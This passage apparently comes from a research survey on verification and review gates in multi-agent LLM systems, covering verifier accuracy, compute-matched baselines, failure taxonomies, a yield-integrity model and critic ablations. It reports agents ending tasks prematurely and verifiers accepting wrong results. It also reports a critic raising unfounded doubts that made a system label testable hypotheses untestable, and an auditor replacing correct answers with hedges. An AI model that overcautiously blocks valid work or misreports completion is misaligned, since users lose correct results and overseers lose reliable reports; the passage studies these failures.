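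Tests should also record wrong acceptances and successful tasks separately. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) added a verifier to the end of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop. The verifier ran on the same model as the agent, read at most the last eight messages and couldn't look at the database. It rejected 83 of 137 wrong results and 16 of 92 correct ones, so it accepted about 39% of wrong results (α) and about 83% of correct ones (β). The share of runs that ended with the system accepting a wrong result as complete fell from 57.2% to 21.0%. But the verifier couldn't make any more tasks succeed, because the system did nothing after a rejection. In a smaller test on airline tasks, it rejected the same share of wrong results, 61%, but also rejected 7 of 17 correct ones.

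### Giving a single agent the same budget

Review uses computation that a single agent might use just as well. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) therefore compares a team with the best single agent using the same total amount of computation.

The result can depend on which measure of resource use researchers match between systems. In a pilot for *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote, so matching total tokens would mostly have penalized a team for duplicated prompts. The study instead caps the tokens the whole system writes, including hidden reasoning and messages between agents. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) tunes its single agent on separate development cases until its token use is within 10% of the team's.

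*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared a single agent with a chain of agents given the same total allowance of thinking tokens. On one set of questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the chain scored 46.2% and the single agent 33.3% at 100 tokens, the smallest allowance. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent scored 55.1% and the chain 50.7%, and the single agent stayed ahead up to 10,000. The allowance didn't cover visible text, and at 100 tokens the chain wrote 527 words of it, compared with the single agent's 138. The chain may have led at that allowance because it reasoned in its visible text.

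Running a single agent several times is another fair baseline. Liu ran the single reviewer three times and counted a defect if any run reported it. With the two Claude models, this gave a better balance of catches and false alarms than the team did, but used more tokens. *PACE* (2026) lists similar results for debate between agents. In one study, taking the most common of several answers from one model did at least as well as debate in 93% of matched settings. These experiments test teams in general, so they don't rule out a benefit from a well-placed reviewer.

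### Central coordination and error amplification

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design. In the independent design, agents work separately and the system joins their outputs without comparing them. In the centralised design, an orchestrator hands out subtasks and checks the results, much like a parent in a task tree. The other two designs let agents debate, with or without an orchestrator.

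The table shows how average success changed relative to the single agent.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent, financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus, web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| WorkBench, business tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software issues | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench, command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
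| PlanCraft, crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Financial analysis splits into news, company filings and operations, which agents can study in parallel, but crafting doesn't split this way. In one case, a single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and made a wall in three turns. The centralised team gave the recipe and the inventory to separate agents, although looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. Across the benchmarks, teams tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. The results for software issues and command-line tasks are less certain, because each combination used only 20 tasks.

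Kim and colleagues matched the designs on reasoning tokens (an average of 4,800 per trial) and maximum iterations. But the centralised teams took 27.7 turns on average, against 7.2 for the single agent, and had about a third as many successes per token. The budgets therefore weren't fully equal, and the differences favoured the teams.

The paper's best-known figures are its "error amplification" factors of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. These are estimates of the extra work caused by coordination failures, not of the number of extra wrong answers. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of team failures to single-agent failures at only about 1.1 to 1.3. Calculated from average success rates, the ratio is 1.18 for independent teams and 1.01 for centralised ones. Error amplification had no significant effect on success once the analysis controlled for other features of coordination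 (p = 0.658).

The experiment also can't isolate review, because an orchestrator plans and combines the work as well as checking it.

### How often verification fails

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of several multi-agent systems into 14 types. Verification problems make up 23.5% of the failure labels: 9.1% for incorrect verification, 8.2% for missing or incomplete verification and 6.2% for ending too early. One run can have several labels. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (Rong He, 2026) counts runs instead of labels and finds at least one verification problem in 55.2% of the 1,642 published records.

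Neither number measures the share of failures that better review would prevent, because a missing check doesn't cause the original error, and a good check might also catch errors with other labels. More direct evidence comes from ChatDev, a system whose agents play roles in a software company, where adding a check against the task's high-level goal improved success by 15.6%. Cemri and colleagues still warn that a verifier is no "silver bullet".

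*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to its own agents. Incorrect verification occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. Part of the gap between failed and successful runs follows from the definition, since an agent can wrongly approve an error only if there is one.

### Yield and integrity

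Review also has to be weighed against what a task tree loses as results travel upwards. Yield is the number of the leaves' findings that reach the final answer. Integrity is the probability that no wrong item has entered the root's context. That context lasts for the whole task, unlike the contexts of the agents below.

He's model of a tree with k levels of agents and N findings is

yield = Cᵏ × μᵏ⁻¹ × N⁰·⁶⁶

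integrity = (1 − ε)^(N^(1/k))

C is the probability that a single item survives one summary, μ is the probability that a child's work matches what its parent asked for, and ε is the probability that an item entering the root's context is wrong. The exponent 0.66 reflects that agents use a smaller share of what they read as their context fills up.

He estimated these values from existing public records, without running any agents. When a search returned one result, the agent mentioned it in its next turn 57.1% of the time, so C = 0.571. He estimated μ = 0.939 from records of multi-agent runs. With these values, each extra level keeps about 54% of the findings. The next table applies the model to 100 findings with ε = 0.02.

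| Levels of agents | Findings in the final answer | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9 | 13% |
| 2 | 6.4 | 82% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 91% |

Multiplying the columns shows that two levels are best here, and two or three are best for most realistic tasks. Splitting a task also saves tokens because each agent has less to reread. With the same token budget, two levels deliver more findings than one level when a task has more than 403 findings.

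The root of a two-level tree reads ten summaries instead of 100 findings. The gain in integrity depends on the strong assumption that each summary has the same 2% chance of being wrong as a single finding. If children passed on all their errors, 18% of the summaries would contain one and integrity would fall back to 13%. The tree therefore improves integrity only if something stops errors before they reach the root.

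The model contains no reviewer, but one is simple to add. If the sales report's reviewer checked all 100 findings, 0.4% would be wrong and accepted, and a single agent's integrity would rise from 13% to 67%. The reviewer would also reject 10% of the correct findings, which would lower the yield unless other agents replaced those findings.

These estimates are rough. C comes from one kind of research agent and counts an item as lost even if the agent had no use for it. The integrity formula also treats one wrong item as a complete failure.

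### Removing or replacing the reviewer

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues compared 17 ways of checking a coding agent's work in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), using seven models and about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks. In the best group of designs, a separate critic started in a new session, ran its own checks and sent its findings back for repair. The critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, a fairly cheap model. The table shows the range of average gains in percentage points and the cost relative to the same agent without added checks.

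| Type of check | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93 to 1.08 |
| Reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85 to 1.12 |
| Self-check at the end | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | up to 1.76 |
| Separate critic | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00 to 1.25 |

The critic helped by finding cases that the agent hadn't tested. One agent translated a COBOL program into Python, and the translation passed the agent's own tests. The critic then tried a subtraction with a negative result and found that the Python program wrote a minus sign where the old format had no room for one. The agent fixed this, and the program passed the benchmark's tests.

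Some scores fell, which the averages don't show. One critic design lowered GLM-5.2's score on SWE-bench Verified by 3.4 points, and one request for a self-check lowered DeepSeek V4-Flash's score on Terminal-Bench by 10.7 points.

The best self-check at the end rejected the agent's claim to be finished and told it to continue, without anyone examining the work. This is close to a sham reviewer, yet it gained 6.0 and 6.2 points. On SWE-bench Verified, the best critic gained just 0.4 points more. Much of the benefit there may come from giving the agent another attempt, although the critic achieved it at about two-thirds of the cost.

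Additional critics helped less than the first. On Terminal-Bench, one critic raised accuracy from 56.8% to 62.7%, and four raised it to 65.8% at 1.33 times the total cost of using one. The researchers chose some tasks because they left room for improvement, so gains on the full benchmarks may be smaller.

Checking finished answers can also make them worse. *Vestrum* (2026) describes a system that searches for good harness designs. One auditor the system tried rewrote 82 of 120 finished answers, repairing 5 and breaking 9. Another changed 22 answers, improving 2 and making 6 worse, three of them by replacing a correct answer with a hedge. Checks that compared intermediate results with their evidence worked better. Switching them off lowered scores from 70.8 to 64.1 on one benchmark and from 75.1% to 73.2% on another.

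Reviewing more stages of a task can make the final result worse. In *VERITAS* (2026), a system that tests hypotheses using images, a critic normally checks code execution. Having it also review planning and interpretation lowered evidence accuracy by 10.2 points and final verdict accuracy by 4.9 points. The critic raised unfounded doubts about whether tests were feasible, which led the system to mark testable hypotheses as untestable.

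*OS-Themis* (2026) judges whether agents have completed tasks on a screen. A reviewer acting as a critic made its approvals more reliable, raising their precision from 85.7% to 92.8%, but the share of real successes it recognised fell from 88.4% to 82.3%. Overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 86.9% to 88.0%.

Other ablations also favour review but are less informative. *Meta-Agent* (2026), which builds multi-agent systems from task descriptions, scored 7.1 points lower on a reading benchmark without verification during construction, its largest drop from removing any one component. In *An Evidence-Grounded Multi-Agent System for High-Level Bio-Robot Design* (2026), removing the review stage increased false reports of missing parts from 3 to 10 over 50 queries, though random variation between runs may explain some of the increase. For the computer-using agent in *Towards Hyper Agents for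 Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026), removing the check after each action lowered the score by 2 points on 49 tasks, but each version was run only once, so the difference could easily be chance.

Neither these ablations nor OneManCompany's PRDBench test removes an accept-or-reject gate from a tree that can split its tasks again.

### When a gate is worth its cost

Zhang, Xu and Chen's verifier cost less than one cent per task. They compared its value with the value of a prewritten plan, which raises the number of tasks the agent completes successfully. If a wrong acceptance costs $2, the plan is worth $1.97 per task and the verifier $1.53. If a wrong acceptance costs $200, the plan is worth $35.13 per task and the verifier $97.31.

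Their calculation leaves out the cost of holding back correct results. Including it, a gate without repair pays for itself when

(1 − p)(1 − α) × L > p(1 − β) × H + c

Here L is the loss avoided by stopping a wrong result, H is the loss caused by rejecting a correct one, and c is the cost of the review. The table uses the shop verifier's rejection rates, 61% for wrong results and 17% for correct ones, and leaves out c.

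| Results that are correct | Wrong results stopped, per 100 | Correct results rejected, per 100 | L must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 36.6 | 6.8 | 0.19 × H |
| 70% | 18.3 | 11.9 | 0.65 × H |
| 90% | 6.1 | 15.3 | 2.5 × H |
| 95% | 3.1 | 16.2 | 5.3 × H |

A reviewer that is well worth using when most work is wrong may not be worth using when nearly all of it is right. Switching to a better model can therefore make a review gate no longer worthwhile, even if α and β stay the same.

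The amount of rework an error causes matters here, as it does for the acceptance threshold. Suppose 90% of the sales report's leaves are correct and redoing a leaf takes 2 units of work, so H = 2 and L must exceed 5. Stopping an error saves 10 units of rework at the export, 8 at the cleaned orders and 6 at the regional totals, so this verifier would be worth using on all three if running it took almost no work. Stopping an error saves only 4 units at the comparison with last year. Reviewing that leaf or the two texts would make sense only if an error in them could harm someone who relies on the report.
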